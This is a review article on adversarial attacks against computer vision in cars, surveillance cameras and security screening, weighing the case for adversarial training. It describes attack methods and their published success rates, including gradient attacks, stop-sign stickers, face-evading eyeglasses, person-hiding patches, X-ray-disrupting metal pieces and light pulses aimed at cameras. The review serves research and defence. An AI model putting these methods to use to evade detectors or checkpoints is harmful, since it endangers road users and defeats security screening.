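# Defending safety-critical computer vision against adversarial attacks, and the case for adversarial training

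## Adversarial attacks on vision and the case for defence

Computer vision is the branch of artificial intelligence that extracts information from images, for example to help a car find its lane or to match a traveller's face to a passport. An adversarial attack on a vision system is a deliberate change to what its camera captures, meant to cause an error. The change may be too faint for a person to notice, or it may be visible but look harmless, like a few stickers on a road sign. Nearly all current vision software uses neural networks, which learn from large collections of labelled images, and researchers have known since 2013 that certain small changes to an image can mislead them. Much of the work since then has gone into defences. One of the oldest is adversarial training, in which developers train a model on altered images that are generated throughout training to mislead the model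 as it currently stands. It is still disputed whether cars, surveillance cameras and security checkpoints need such a defence, and whether the benefits of adversarial training outweigh its drawbacks.

### What a vision model outputs

A model receives an image as a grid of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel, or three if the image is in colour. An image classifier turns the grid into a score for each category on a fixed list and usually rescales the scores into probabilities that add up to one. It then labels the whole image with the highest-scoring category.

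A car needs an object detector to locate and count the things around it. In *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers*, Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020) describe the goal as a set of boxes, each with a category label. Their detector, DETR, always produces the same number of candidate boxes and learns to label the surplus ones "no object". A detector of this kind makes up to 100 predictions (or whatever number its designers choose), each with a location, a category and a confidence score, and returns those with the highest confidence (*A Survey of Self-Supervised and Few-Shot Object Detection*, 2021). The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still teaches this design.

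An attacker can make a stop sign disappear from a detector's output by pushing its confidence score below the level at which the software discards a box, without making the sign look like something else. An attack that stops a real object from being detected is a hiding attack, and one that causes a false detection is an appearing attack, terms that *NaturalAE* (2020) credits to Zhao and colleagues. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes detectors as somewhat harder targets than classifiers because the attacker has to defeat several overlapping boxes of different sizes at once.

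### The discovery

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong while a person would still judge it correctly. The name comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest change r to an image x that makes a network give x + r a chosen wrong label l, with every pixel still inside the valid range. The exact answer is hard to compute, so they approximated it with a standard optimisation routine, which found a hard-to-see change for every network and image they tried. In one demonstration, AlexNet, the network that had set off the deep-learning boom a year earlier, labelled a series of randomly chosen, slightly altered pictures "ostrich".

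The networks were far more vulnerable to adversarial changes than to random noise. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, two of the networks tested misread every training image once adversarial changes averaged about 0.06 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors in the same two networks. Even when noise was so heavy that a person could hardly read the digits, 51 percent were still classified correctly. The altered digits also fooled models other than the one they were made for, an effect now called transfer, but the error rate on the second model ranged from 2 to 87 percent depending on the pair of models.

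Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) independently developed a similar method in computer security, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which they presented in 2013 and posted online in 2017. Their attacker starts with a file that a classifier flags as malicious and changes it step by step in the direction that lowers the classifier's score fastest. If the altered file differs too much from the original, the procedure moves it back to the edge of the permitted region. In a toy example, the attack altered a handwritten 3 until a linear classifier labelled it a 7, though to the eye it only weakly resembled one. On real PDF malware, adding five to ten keywords almost always evaded a linear classifier. An attacker who could not inspect the classifier, and instead trained a copy on 100 samples to imitate it, did only slightly worse.

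That study contained an early example of a long-running problem with defences. The neural networks at first seemed much more robust than the other classifiers, but only because their score was nearly flat over large regions, so the downhill search had no slope to follow. When the researchers added a term that pulled the search towards legitimate files, the attack succeeded against the networks too.

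Vassilev and colleagues trace attacks of this kind to theoretical work from 1988 and to studies of spam filters in 2004. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a survey of twenty years of research, Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026) call it a misconception that the field began in 2014. Deep learning brought the same weakness into systems that steer vehicles.

### Threat models

Calling a model "vulnerable" or "robust" means little without a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can change.

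The main distinction between attack goals is whether they are targeted or untargeted. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives one particular wrong answer, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer. An attacker who wants to enter a building as a specific employee needs a targeted attack, but one who wants to evade a watchlist needs only an untargeted attack, since any identity not on the list will do.

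Attackers vary in how much they know about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture and all its learned weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker can't see the model's internals and must either use its answers to chosen queries or build the attack on a substitute model and rely on it transferring to the target. Many real cases fall in between. White-box access to a commercial car's model is often unrealistic, but Vassilev and colleagues defend assuming it as a way to measure the worst case. Their definition of white-box attacks includes adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they have to beat.

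The perturbation set contains every altered version of an input that the threat model allows. Most research uses the set of images in which each pixel differs from the original by at most ε (epsilon), for example 8/255 of the full brightness range. Other sets limit the total change or the number of pixels that may change. An attacker using an adversarial patch can alter only one area, such as a printed square, but can put anything inside it.

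These sets are convenient to compute with, and critics have long said that this is their main appeal. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, note that shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is nearly invisible to a person but counts as a large change under any of the usual distance measures. They list five levels of freedom an attacker might have, ranging from changes nobody could detect, through changes that only have to preserve the content or look unsuspicious, to no restriction at all. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need undetectable changes, but found no compelling example. They therefore define an adversarial example more broadly than usual, as any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake.

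Finally, attacks differ in the access they require. An attacker with digital access can edit the model's input directly, while one with only physical access has to change the scene in a way that survives printing, distance, viewing angle, weather and the camera's own processing. It was an open question whether small perturbations could survive this at all until *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) showed that many survived being printed and photographed with a phone. Someone who wants to interfere with a passing car will normally have little more than physical access.

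### How small changes add up

The simplest attack in wide use comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Training a network means lowering its loss L, a number that is large when the network gives the correct answer a low probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, written ∇L, records for each pixel whether brightening it would raise or lower that number, and how steeply. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image:

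x' = x + ε·sign(∇L)

The fast gradient sign method shifts every pixel by exactly ε, up or down, in whichever direction raises the loss. It needs one backward pass through the network. On MNIST, where images consist almost entirely of ink and blank paper, one network misclassified 89.4 percent of the digits altered with a large ε of 0.25, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent in its wrong answers.

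Goodfellow and colleagues explained why so crude a step works by considering a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the products and decides by whether the total is positive. A greyscale picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels. Suppose every weight is either +0.02 or −0.02, brightness runs from 0 to 1, and ε is 4/255, or about 0.0157. To lower the score, an attacker darkens each pixel that has a positive weight by ε and brightens each pixel that has a negative one by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by only 0.02 × 0.0157, or roughly 0.0003, but together the 50,176 changes lower it by about 15.7 (ignoring pixels that are already fully black or white). A picture that scored +10 then scores −5.7, which reverses the classifier's decision. In general, the score falls by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, here 1,003.5.

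Now let a coin toss decide the direction for each pixel. The changes are just as large, but nearly all of them cancel, and what remains grows only with the square root of the number of pixels. The score typically moves by ε‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. That comes to about 0.07. The aligned change is 224 times as strong as the random one, and 224 is the square root of 50,176. Random noise would have to land 224 standard deviations from its average to do the same damage, which for practical purposes never happens. (When the weights differ in size the ratio is smaller, since the square root of the number of pixels is its upper limit.)

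Theorists have also studied this gap by calculating how much noise of each kind a classifier can withstand. In an example with 2,500 dimensions, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) finds that a linear classifier withstands random noise at least 15 times as large as the adversarial change that defeats it. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) finds that an attacker who controls only a random one percent of the dimensions needs a change just ten times the unrestricted minimum, which may still be invisible on a detailed picture. A model can therefore pass any amount of testing with random noise and still be easy to attack.

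Deep networks are not linear, though, so this arithmetic may not explain their failures. Goodfellow and colleagues thought it did, because designers build networks from nearly linear parts to make them easy to train. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found it false. An image and its adversarial version usually lie in different linear regions of the network, and the function is less linear along the attack direction than along a random one. Another account from 2019 holds that models rely on patterns that predict the label on ordinary images but do not survive small perturbations. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, point instead to superposition, in which a network represents more features than its internal representation has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another. They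 also say that no explanation is widely accepted. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) tries to combine the last two accounts, and its experiments on synthetic data suggest that adversarial training makes a network drop exactly the fragile features. The attacks work, but their cause remains unsettled after more than a decade.

The bending has a practical consequence. If the loss curves inside the perturbation set, a single straight step can miss the worst point in it. Kurakin and colleagues therefore applied the fast gradient sign method repeatedly, moving each pixel by one brightness level out of 255 at a time and clipping the result so that it stayed within ε of the original. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned this into the attack that researchers now call PGD, for projected gradient descent:

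x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α·sign(∇L) )

The attack starts at a random point in the perturbation set. It computes the gradient of the loss at the current image x(t) and takes a step of size α that raises the loss. If the step leaves the set, the projection Π moves the image back to the nearest point in it. For a per-pixel limit, Π takes any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value and sets it back to that limit. The attack repeats these steps, and it is usually run from several random starts.

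Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on individual images and found that the final loss values clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better. Their experiments support the conjecture, but it covers only attacks of that kind within that perturbation set. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still calls PGD the standard benchmark attack and uses it on openly available models that handle both images and text.

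Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model gets right, and robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under a stated attack. Since a better attack might succeed where PGD failed, robust accuracy is an upper limit on the model's accuracy against the worst change in the set. Gilmer and colleagues warn that this limit can be loose.

### What vision decides, and what its errors cost

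*Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) lists the driving tasks for which researchers have found such attacks, including recognising traffic signs, detecting other vehicles, marking out lanes and predicting where other road users will go. The car uses the output to decide how to brake and steer, often within a fraction of a second. A missed pedestrian or stop sign can kill someone. A false detection is usually less dangerous, but a car that brakes hard for a nonexistent obstacle may be hit from behind.

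Surveillance software detects people, follows them from camera to camera and compares their faces with a watchlist. When it misses someone the operator is looking for, very likely nobody ever finds out. A false match may lead a guard or police officer to stop, question or detain the wrong person.

Security screening covers X-ray images of luggage and face checks at doors and borders. A miss lets a weapon or an impostor through. A false alarm on a bag means a few minutes of searching by hand, which adds up at a large airport, and staff who see too many false alarms stop taking them seriously. In many of these settings a person works alongside the software, so an attacker has to fool both. Gilmer and colleagues observe that someone trying to pass a guarded checkpoint would do better with a good prosthetic disguise, which fools both, than with patterned glasses that fool only the software.

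### The argument in five premises

Calls for defence go back almost as far as the attacks. Mądry and colleagues named cars and face recognition when they called resistance to adversarial inputs a "crucial design goal". *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) still counts adversarial examples as a fundamental challenge for safety-critical uses, and *Defense That Attacks* (2025) declares the danger in fields such as driving and surveillance "no longer theoretical". Such statements tend to open a paper and run several claims together. Taken apart, the argument needs five:

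1. An attacker can make vision models err with small or local changes to what the camera takes in.
2. The error survives in the whole system, so that the car, the camera network or the checkpoint does the wrong thing.
3. Someone has reason to cause it, and to cause it in this way.
4. The harm is serious.
5. A defence exists whose benefit exceeds its cost.

The conclusion is that developers must defend these systems, and that adversarial training should be part of the defence. All five premises have to hold at least to some degree, though the third and fourth can make up for each other. For example, an unlikely attack may still justify a defence if it could kill many people.

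Experiments on models provide evidence about the first premise. They are cheap and repeatable, and they can measure exactly how often a given attack succeeds under a given threat model, but they cannot show what happens after the model produces its answer.

Testing the second premise requires complete systems. Tekeste and colleagues treat robustness as a property of a model and safety as a property of a system. A car may also compare successive video frames, consult a map, or use radar, so an error by the vision model need not make the car unsafe. *AD²* (2026), a study of driving software, argues that most earlier work attacks one module in isolation and so fails to capture how a perturbation spreads through the controls. Closed-loop tests capture this better, because the model's outputs steer the vehicle and so determine what it sees next. Commercial products can also be tested. *Revisiting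 Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tried published hiding attacks on commercial sign-recognition systems. It chose hiding attacks because a sign the system never detects most directly defeats the system's purpose.

Laboratory experiments provide almost no evidence about whether people have a motive to attack vision systems. That evidence has to come from incident records and surveys of the practitioners who run these systems. It is hard to interpret, because a lack of reported attacks may mean that nobody attacks or that nobody notices. The best-known doubt about motive comes from Gilmer and colleagues, who ask why anyone would craft a subtle adversarial stop sign when knocking the sign over is easier, takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. They add that a car has to cope with missing signs anyway, since wind and neglect also remove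 them.

The fourth premise is the easiest to establish when the harm is a collision. But the size of the harm depends on what else could prevent an error from causing injury, so closed-loop tests and accident records are relevant here too, and the answer may differ between a motorway and a luggage scanner.

For the fifth, defences are compared with a standard model, meaning one trained without adversarial examples. Benchmarks measure how much robust accuracy a defence adds and how much clean accuracy it removes. Theory can show whether some of that loss is unavoidable. Vassilev and colleagues count adversarial training among the three kinds of defence that have proved resilient, but note that it usually lowers accuracy on clean data and is computationally demanding. Both drawbacks matter on the road, where almost every sign a car passes is unaltered. *Defense That Attacks* reports that adversarially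 trained models also put other systems at risk, because attacks built with them transfer better. The comparison should also include rival defences, among them certified defences, which come with a proof that no change within a stated set can alter the prediction. A fair comparison tests each defence against adaptive attacks and measures the result on the driving or screening task itself. Laws and technical standards are relevant to the word "must" in the conclusion, since a legislator can require a manufacturer to guard against an attack that nobody has yet carried out.

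## Experiments on vision models, in software and in print

Kurakin and colleagues photographed their printed images from close up and almost straight on. A car's camera, by contrast, records a road sign first as a few dozen pixels in the distance and, a few seconds later, as a large shape passing at an angle. In 2017 researchers began to argue over whether any altered object could keep fooling a model through such changes in distance and angle. In their experiments, as in others on faces, pedestrians and luggage, the researchers choose the model, the attack and the viewing conditions, and then count the errors.

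### A dispute about moving cameras

Researchers who doubted the threat published first. For *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) took 180 photographs of stop signs from the passenger window of a car. They cropped the signs from 100 of these photographs, altered each sign with three standard attacks on the object detector YOLO, printed the results on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. Because A4 paper is much smaller than a road sign, they treated these distances as equivalent to a few metres on the road.

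At 0.5 metres, YOLO found 65 percent of the unaltered prints but 29 percent of those altered by the most effective attack. At 1.5 metres it found 28 percent of the unaltered prints and 27 percent of the altered ones, so the attack had almost no effect. The researchers concluded that a car would miss an altered sign only within a small range of distances, and would therefore make the right decision most of the time.

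Lu and colleagues' data supported a weaker claim than their paper's title. A detector that finds only 28 percent of ordinary stop signs gives an attack few detections to suppress, and no car could rely on it. Greater distance did not always weaken the attacks either. In a parallel trial on a sign classifier, one attack did more damage at 1.5 metres than at 0.5. All three attacks had also optimised the sign for a single view. Lu and colleagues recognised this limitation and asked whether anyone could make an example that worked under most viewing conditions. If not, they thought, adversarial examples might be "a curiosity with little practical impact".

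An answer came the same month. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, built the changes of view into the attack itself. An ordinary targeted attack searches for an altered image x' that maximises log P(y | x'), the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a chosen wrong label y. Their method, expectation over transformation, maximises an average:

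E over t in T [ log P(y | t(x')) − λ·d(t(x'), t(x)) ]

Each t is one set of viewing conditions, with a particular distance, angle, brightness and amount of camera noise, and T is the range of conditions the attacker expects. For solid objects, t also includes rendering a three-dimensional model from a random viewpoint. At every step the procedure samples a few of these conditions, works out how the image should change to raise the probability of the wrong label under each, and applies the average change. A pattern that works at only one distance scores poorly on average, so the search moves away from it. In the second term, which penalises visible change, d measures how different the altered and original objects look under the same conditions, and λ sets how much that difference counts.

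Athalye and colleagues first tested their attack on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, with a random target label for each. Over 1,000 random views per picture, the classifier gave the target label 96.4 percent of the time and the correct label 0.9 percent of the time, compared with 70.0 percent correct for the unaltered pictures. For 200 virtual objects, made by pairing ten three-dimensional models with 20 target labels each, the average success rate was 83.4 percent, but it varied widely between objects.

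The researchers then 3D-printed two of the objects in colour and took 100 photographs of each from many angles. The classifier labelled a toy turtle "rifle" in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16 and recognised the turtle in two. It labelled a baseball "espresso" in 59, gave another wrong label in 31 and recognised the baseball in ten. It recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time.

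The experiment used only two printed objects, and the attackers had white-box access. Still, one turtle that fools a good classifier from most sides is enough to show that a changing view is not protection in itself. Fooling a classifier under a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger, more visible change to the object. Most physical attacks therefore use a pattern that anyone can see, and the attacker counts on people taking it for decoration, dirt or graffiti.

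### Stop signs

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, applied a similar idea to real road signs, combining simulated changes of view with photographs of the signs taken from different positions. They attacked two classifiers that they had trained themselves. One covered 17 common American signs and was 91 percent accurate. The other, trained on a German collection with American stop signs swapped in, was 95.7 percent accurate. The researchers had white-box access and covered the sign with either a full-size printed poster or a few black and white stickers. They counted an attack as a success only if the classifier classified the stop sign as a speed limit that they had chosen beforehand.

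In the stationary tests, the researchers photographed each sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 1.5 and 12 metres away. The poster and one set of stickers fooled the first classifier from all 15 positions, and a second set of stickers, which imitated graffiti, fooled it from 10. Stickers made for the other classifier fooled that one from 12.

For the drive-by tests, the researchers mounted a phone on a car, started filming about 75 metres from the sign and drove past it at up to 32 km/h. They then classified every tenth frame. The first classifier made no errors in a baseline drive with a clean sign. The poster fooled it in all of the tested frames, and the stickers fooled it in 84.8 percent. The stickers fooled the second classifier in 87.5 percent of frames.

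The experiment's weak point is that the researchers cropped every frame to the sign by hand, so that the sign always filled the picture in much the same way. A car would need a detector to find the sign. When the researchers cropped roughly at random instead, the stickers produced the chosen speed limit in only 70 percent of cases on the first classifier and 60 percent on the second, though the classifiers still gave some wrong label in 90 and 100 percent of cases, respectively.

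The doubters made the same objection. Eykholt's team shared its data with them, and their October 2017 paper, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, reported that two common detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, still detected the stop signs with stickers on them.

Two months later, three of the four doubters, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), reported working attacks on detectors in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*. They filmed 22 approaches to stop signs and optimised patterns on frames from 12 of them. When they pasted the patterns into the footage, Faster R-CNN found the altered signs in 12 of 260 frames. Printed patterns were much less effective. The researchers stuck three patterns on a real sign and drove past. With the first two, the detector found the altered sign in 65 and 43 percent of frames, much like the 58 and 48 percent for an ordinary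 sign nearby. Only the third pattern, which was far more extreme, made a clear difference, at 37 percent against 74. The ordinary signs were smaller than the altered ones, so these comparisons are rough. Patterns confined to a small part of a stop sign rarely worked, and on faces they never did. Lu and colleagues suggested that the step in which a detector proposes its boxes acts as a natural defence.

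Within a year, attacks using stickers also worked. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) added the sign's position in the image to the simulated conditions and attacked YOLO v2. They filmed the altered sign for several seconds in each setting, starting nine metres away, and counted the frames in which the detector missed it. They also ran the same videos through Faster R-CNN, which had not been used to make the patterns.

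| Share of frames in which the detector missed the stop sign | Poster, indoors | Stickers, indoors | Poster, outdoors | Stickers, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 (white-box) | 85.6% | 85.0% | 72.5% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN (transfer) | 85.9% | 58.9% | 40.2% | 18.9% |

Daylight and a switch to a detector the stickers had not been designed to fool each made them less effective, and together cut their success rate from 85 to 19 percent. Each percentage comes from 209 to 249 frames, but neighbouring frames in a few seconds of video are nearly identical, so the real sample is closer to a handful of trials. The videos also start nine metres from the sign, which is less than a car needs to stop from 50 km/h, so they cannot show whether the detector would have seen the sign in time to brake. Eykholt and colleagues noted that the patterns failed in poor light, from far away and at sharp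 angles, when the camera could no longer resolve them. They left open whether the attack could defeat a complete driving system.

The same paper contains an early example of an appearing attack, which makes a model detect objects that aren't there. The researchers put several copies of a sticker on a cupboard and an office wall, and YOLO v2 detected stop signs there in 25 to 79 percent of frames, depending on the video.

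### Less conspicuous signs

Later work has tried to make the altered sign look more natural. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, observe that most sticker attacks cover the number or arrow in the middle of a sign, where a driver looks. They confine the change to a thin band along the edge and match its colour and texture to the rest of the sign. The band covers less than a tenth of the image on average.

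The researchers used 265 images from 53 categories to attack four classifiers trained on Chinese road signs. In software, the attack's highest success rates in 100 rounds of training were 92.0 percent for MobileNetV3, 89.2 for ResNet18, 84.1 for a network designed for traffic signs and 80.1 for ResNet50. The rate in a typical round was lower.

For the physical test, the researchers printed altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, straight on and from 15 degrees to either side. All four classifiers recognised the unaltered prints. The altered prints fooled the classifier they were made for in 78.3 percent of photographs and the other three in 43.3 to 51.7 percent. That transfer rate is respectable for a printed attack, though the researchers had printed the examples that transferred best in software. The altered prints fooled the classifiers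 less often as the phone moved farther away.

The paper size and the range of distances are the same as in the sceptics' 2017 experiment. For a road sign 60 to 75 centimetres wide, 1.5 metres scales up to roughly four or five metres. The researchers again cropped the photographs before classifying them, and they used neither a detector nor a moving car. Their evidence for stealth is image-similarity scores, which are only a proxy for what a passing driver would notice. The study shows that an attack can leave the meaningful part of a sign untouched and still work on current types of classifier. The 2017 drive-by tests remain the more realistic test of whether an attack would work on the road.

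### Eyeglasses and face recognition

Wearing something designed to fool a face recognition system is simpler than tampering with a road sign. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of ways to hide a person's identity from cameras, traces wearable attacks to the patterned eyeglass frames that Mahmood Sharif and three colleagues introduced in 2016.

Three of the four researchers wore the frames themselves. They had trained two networks to recognise them, one among ten people and the other among 143. They tested the frames under easy conditions, in a room without outside windows, at a fixed distance from the camera and with a neutral expression, and took 30 to 50 photographs per session. In five of the six pairings of wearer and network, the frames prevented recognition in at least 97 percent of photographs. In the sixth, the wearer needed larger frames and avoided recognition in 80 percent.

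Impersonating a specific person was less reliable than avoiding recognition. Each wearer had one randomly assigned target per network, usually a celebrity. Four of the six attempts succeeded in 88 to 100 percent of photographs, and two in only 16 percent. An operator would normally accept a match only above some level of confidence. When the researchers applied such a threshold, two attempts still succeeded in every photograph, two fell to 75 and 48 percent, and two failed completely. With this attack, it is thus easier to evade a watchlist than to open a door by impersonating someone, though three wearers are too few to say by how much.

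The same study showed why printed attacks need large pixel changes. In software, the researchers could fool the networks by changing each pixel of a face by an average of 1.7 brightness levels, which nobody would notice. But printing a pattern and scanning it back in changed each pixel by an average of 22.9 levels, so the printer's errors would obscure such a faint change.

They also attacked Face++, a commercial recognition service they could query but not inspect. All four attempted impersonations succeeded, after 25 to 134 queries on average. The test was in software only, with the glasses drawn onto the photographs, and the service had to distinguish only ten people.

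A follow-up by Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2019), demonstrated frames that were more robust and less conspicuous. *Face De-Identification* lists later attacks that use cloth masks and medical bandages, including a mask aimed at commercial platforms as well as laboratory models. The survey classes all of these as privacy protection, though the wearer could be a fugitive as well as someone who objects to being identified in the street.

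### Hiding a person from a detector

People are harder to hide than stop signs because their clothing, build and posture vary, so an attacker cannot optimise a pattern for one fixed appearance. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) therefore optimised a patch over many photographs of different pedestrians. The person holds the printed patch, a square about 40 centimetres wide, in front of their body.

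The researchers ran their main test in software, pasting the patch onto people in a standard set of pedestrian photographs and running YOLO v2 on the results. The detector still found 26.5 percent of the people it had found without the patch. With a square of random noise in the same place, it found 87.1 percent, so covering part of the body explains only a small part of the patch's effect. These percentages slightly overstate the detector's performance, because the test used its output on the original photographs as the correct answers and so left out anyone it had missed in them.

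The evidence for the printed patch is much thinner. Thys and colleagues filmed people holding it and judged that it worked "quite well", but they did not report how often it worked. The patch had to be in the right position on the body. It also did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, so an intruder who did not know which detector a building used would be taking a considerable risk.

Thys and colleagues expected that someone could turn the patch into a T-shirt. Others took up the idea. *DePatch* (2024), an attempt to make patches that evade person detectors in the real world, cites an adversarial T-shirt and an "invisibility cloak" among its predecessors.

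### Objects in an X-ray scanner

Printed patterns do not work against a baggage scanner. An X-ray image depends on how much of the beam gets through each item, which follows the rule I = I₀·exp(−μx). I₀ is the beam's intensity before it meets the item, I is its intensity afterwards, x is the item's thickness, and μ depends on the item's density and chemical composition. Ink barely changes the thickness, density or composition, so the colours and textures that other attacks rely on do not show up in the image.

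Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *X-Adv*, changed the shape of an object instead. They used a simulation of the scanner to design small pieces of metal that disturb a detector when they lie in the same bag as a prohibited item, then 3D-printed the pieces and scanned them in a commercial X-ray inspection machine. The metal took up only 1.78 percent of the X-ray image. The researchers did not let it cover the prohibited item, because that would have been ordinary shielding, which has nothing to do with machine learning. They report success both in software and with the printed objects, and they published 5,587 X-ray images, 840 of them adversarial, so that others could test detectors.

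For most of the study, Liu and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever the detector gave the prohibited item any wrong label. By that standard, a detector that mistakes one kind of knife for another has failed, although a guard would still open the bag. The researchers also examined the harder goal of making the detector treat the item as background, which is what a smuggler would want. Even then, an inspector looking at the same screen would see the outline of the weapon, since nothing covers it. The danger is greatest where staff rely on the software to pick out bags for a second look.

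### Attacks on the camera

The attacks so far change the scene, but an attacker can also interfere with how the camera forms its picture. Many cameras use temporal high dynamic range (HDR) imaging to handle glare and deep shadow. They take several exposures of different lengths in quick succession and merge them into one picture, which works as long as the lighting stays the same between exposures. Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, disrupt this process by pointing a pulsing light at the lens. Some exposures then catch more of the light than others, and the merged picture can come out darker than it would without the extra light.

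They tested eight cameras, including phones, home security cameras and a driving device. The effect varied by camera, with some pictures going dark and others becoming overexposed. The darkening was most severe on an iPhone 16 Pro, where 50.0 percent of frames were extremely dark compared with the picture under steady light, and on a Wyze home security camera, at 33.7 percent. The pulsing light set off the Wyze camera's built-in response to poor visibility in all ten trials. Steady light and random flickering never did, so the timing of the pulses must be responsible, not just their brightness.

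The researchers also tested a comma 3X, a device that runs the open-source driver-assistance software OpenPilot, in a fixed position outdoors. In 23.0 percent of frames, the area around a traffic cone became severely dark, and the contrast between the cone and its background fell by up to 90.8 percent. The display showed neither the planned path nor the warning of a blocked path that had appeared in the control trials. Domeke and colleagues do not attribute this to any particular part of the software, and because the device never moved, the test does not show how a car would have steered. The attack needs a clear line of sight and works best at night, at short range and with the light aimed almost directly at the lens. It is not designed for cameras that capture the whole range of brightness in a single shot.

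This attack can't be described by a limit on how much each pixel may change. Adversarial training within ε prepares a model for images that are almost normal, but here the cone may be nearly erased from the image before the model receives it. Because training can't recover what the camera didn't record, the defense has to act earlier. The researchers tried having the software discard any exposure that is inconsistent with the others before merging them. On simulated night scenes, this method caught all 756 corrupted exposures without rejecting a clean one, and reduced the typical brightness error from 60.5 to 12.6 percent. They have not yet shown that it works inside a commercial camera.

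Switching HDR off would be a poor solution, because HDR protects against a cruder attack. *Security of the Image Processing Pipeline for Camera-based Sensing in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reports a test in which researchers shone a laser rangefinder into a camera from just below a stop sign ten metres away. The detector missed the sign with HDR off and found it with HDR on. The test covered only one sign in one set-up, but it illustrates how a feature that removes one weakness can introduce another.

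Thermal cameras, which record heat instead of visible light, are also vulnerable. Liu and colleagues cite attacks on thermal pedestrian detectors that used small bulbs and special clothing. Like the metal objects in the luggage, the bulbs and clothing alter the physical quantity that the sensor measures, so a defence built around small changes in pixel brightness may do little against them.

### From frames to decisions

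Separate groups have fooled classifiers, detectors and face recognition networks with objects made of paper, plastic and metal, and some researchers who doubted this was possible later did it themselves. The weakness clearly extends beyond one network or one kind of image. Its practical importance is much harder to judge from these experiments, because nearly all of them report the share of frames or photographs in which the attack worked, while a car acts on a whole sequence of frames.

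The rule for combining frames can greatly change how often an attack succeeds. Eykholt and colleagues expect a car to go by the majority of its predictions, which would raise the success rate of an attack that works in most frames and lower that of an attack that works in few. Suppose the car examines 11 frames of a stop sign and errors in different frames are independent. The outdoor stickers hid the sign from YOLO v2 in 63.5 percent of frames, so a majority vote would miss the sign about 82 percent of the time. They hid it from Faster R-CNN in 18.9 percent of frames, so the vote would miss it less than 1 percent of the time.

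If the car instead stopped after a single detection, even the attack on YOLO v2 would succeed less than 1 percent of the time. But it would also brake for every false detection, so an attacker could make it brake by putting a sticker on a wall.

Real frames are not independent, because a pattern that works now will probably still work a tenth of a second later. In the extreme case, all 11 frames fail or succeed together, so voting changes nothing and the stickers hide the sign 63.5 or 18.9 percent of the time under either rule. A real car would fall somewhere between independence and this extreme, and finding out where requires tests on the car itself.

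## Tests on whole driving systems and commercial cameras

Detecting a stop sign is the first of several steps in braking for it. In most driving software, a tracker links detections from successive frames into a single object, a planner decides where the car should stop, and a controller applies the brakes. A detection error changes what the car does only if it carries through all the later steps. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) runs several of the published attacks through these steps in a simulator.

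### From missed frames to missed stops

Wang and colleagues printed full-size stop signs altered with three published attacks, put them up beside a road and filmed them from 45 metres away down to 4. They divided this distance into nine stretches and measured how often the detector under attack found the sign in each. Then they drove a simulated car towards a simulated stop sign at 25, 30 and 35 mph (40, 48 and 56 km/h), ten times at each speed. The simulator supplied perfect detections of the sign, and the researchers deleted some at random to match the detection rates they had measured on film. The simulated car used the planner from Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, and the braking control from OpenPilot.

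The attacks hid the sign from the detectors in 5 to 71 percent of frames, but the simulated car never ran the altered stop sign at speeds where it reliably stopped for an unaltered one. This is mostly because of the tracker, which starts following a sign after a few consecutive detections and drops it only after a run of misses. The car stops in time if the tracker is still following the sign when the car reaches its braking distance, which is about 15 metres at 48 km/h. Between 15 and 20 metres, one of the detectors still found the altered sign in 90.4 percent of frames.

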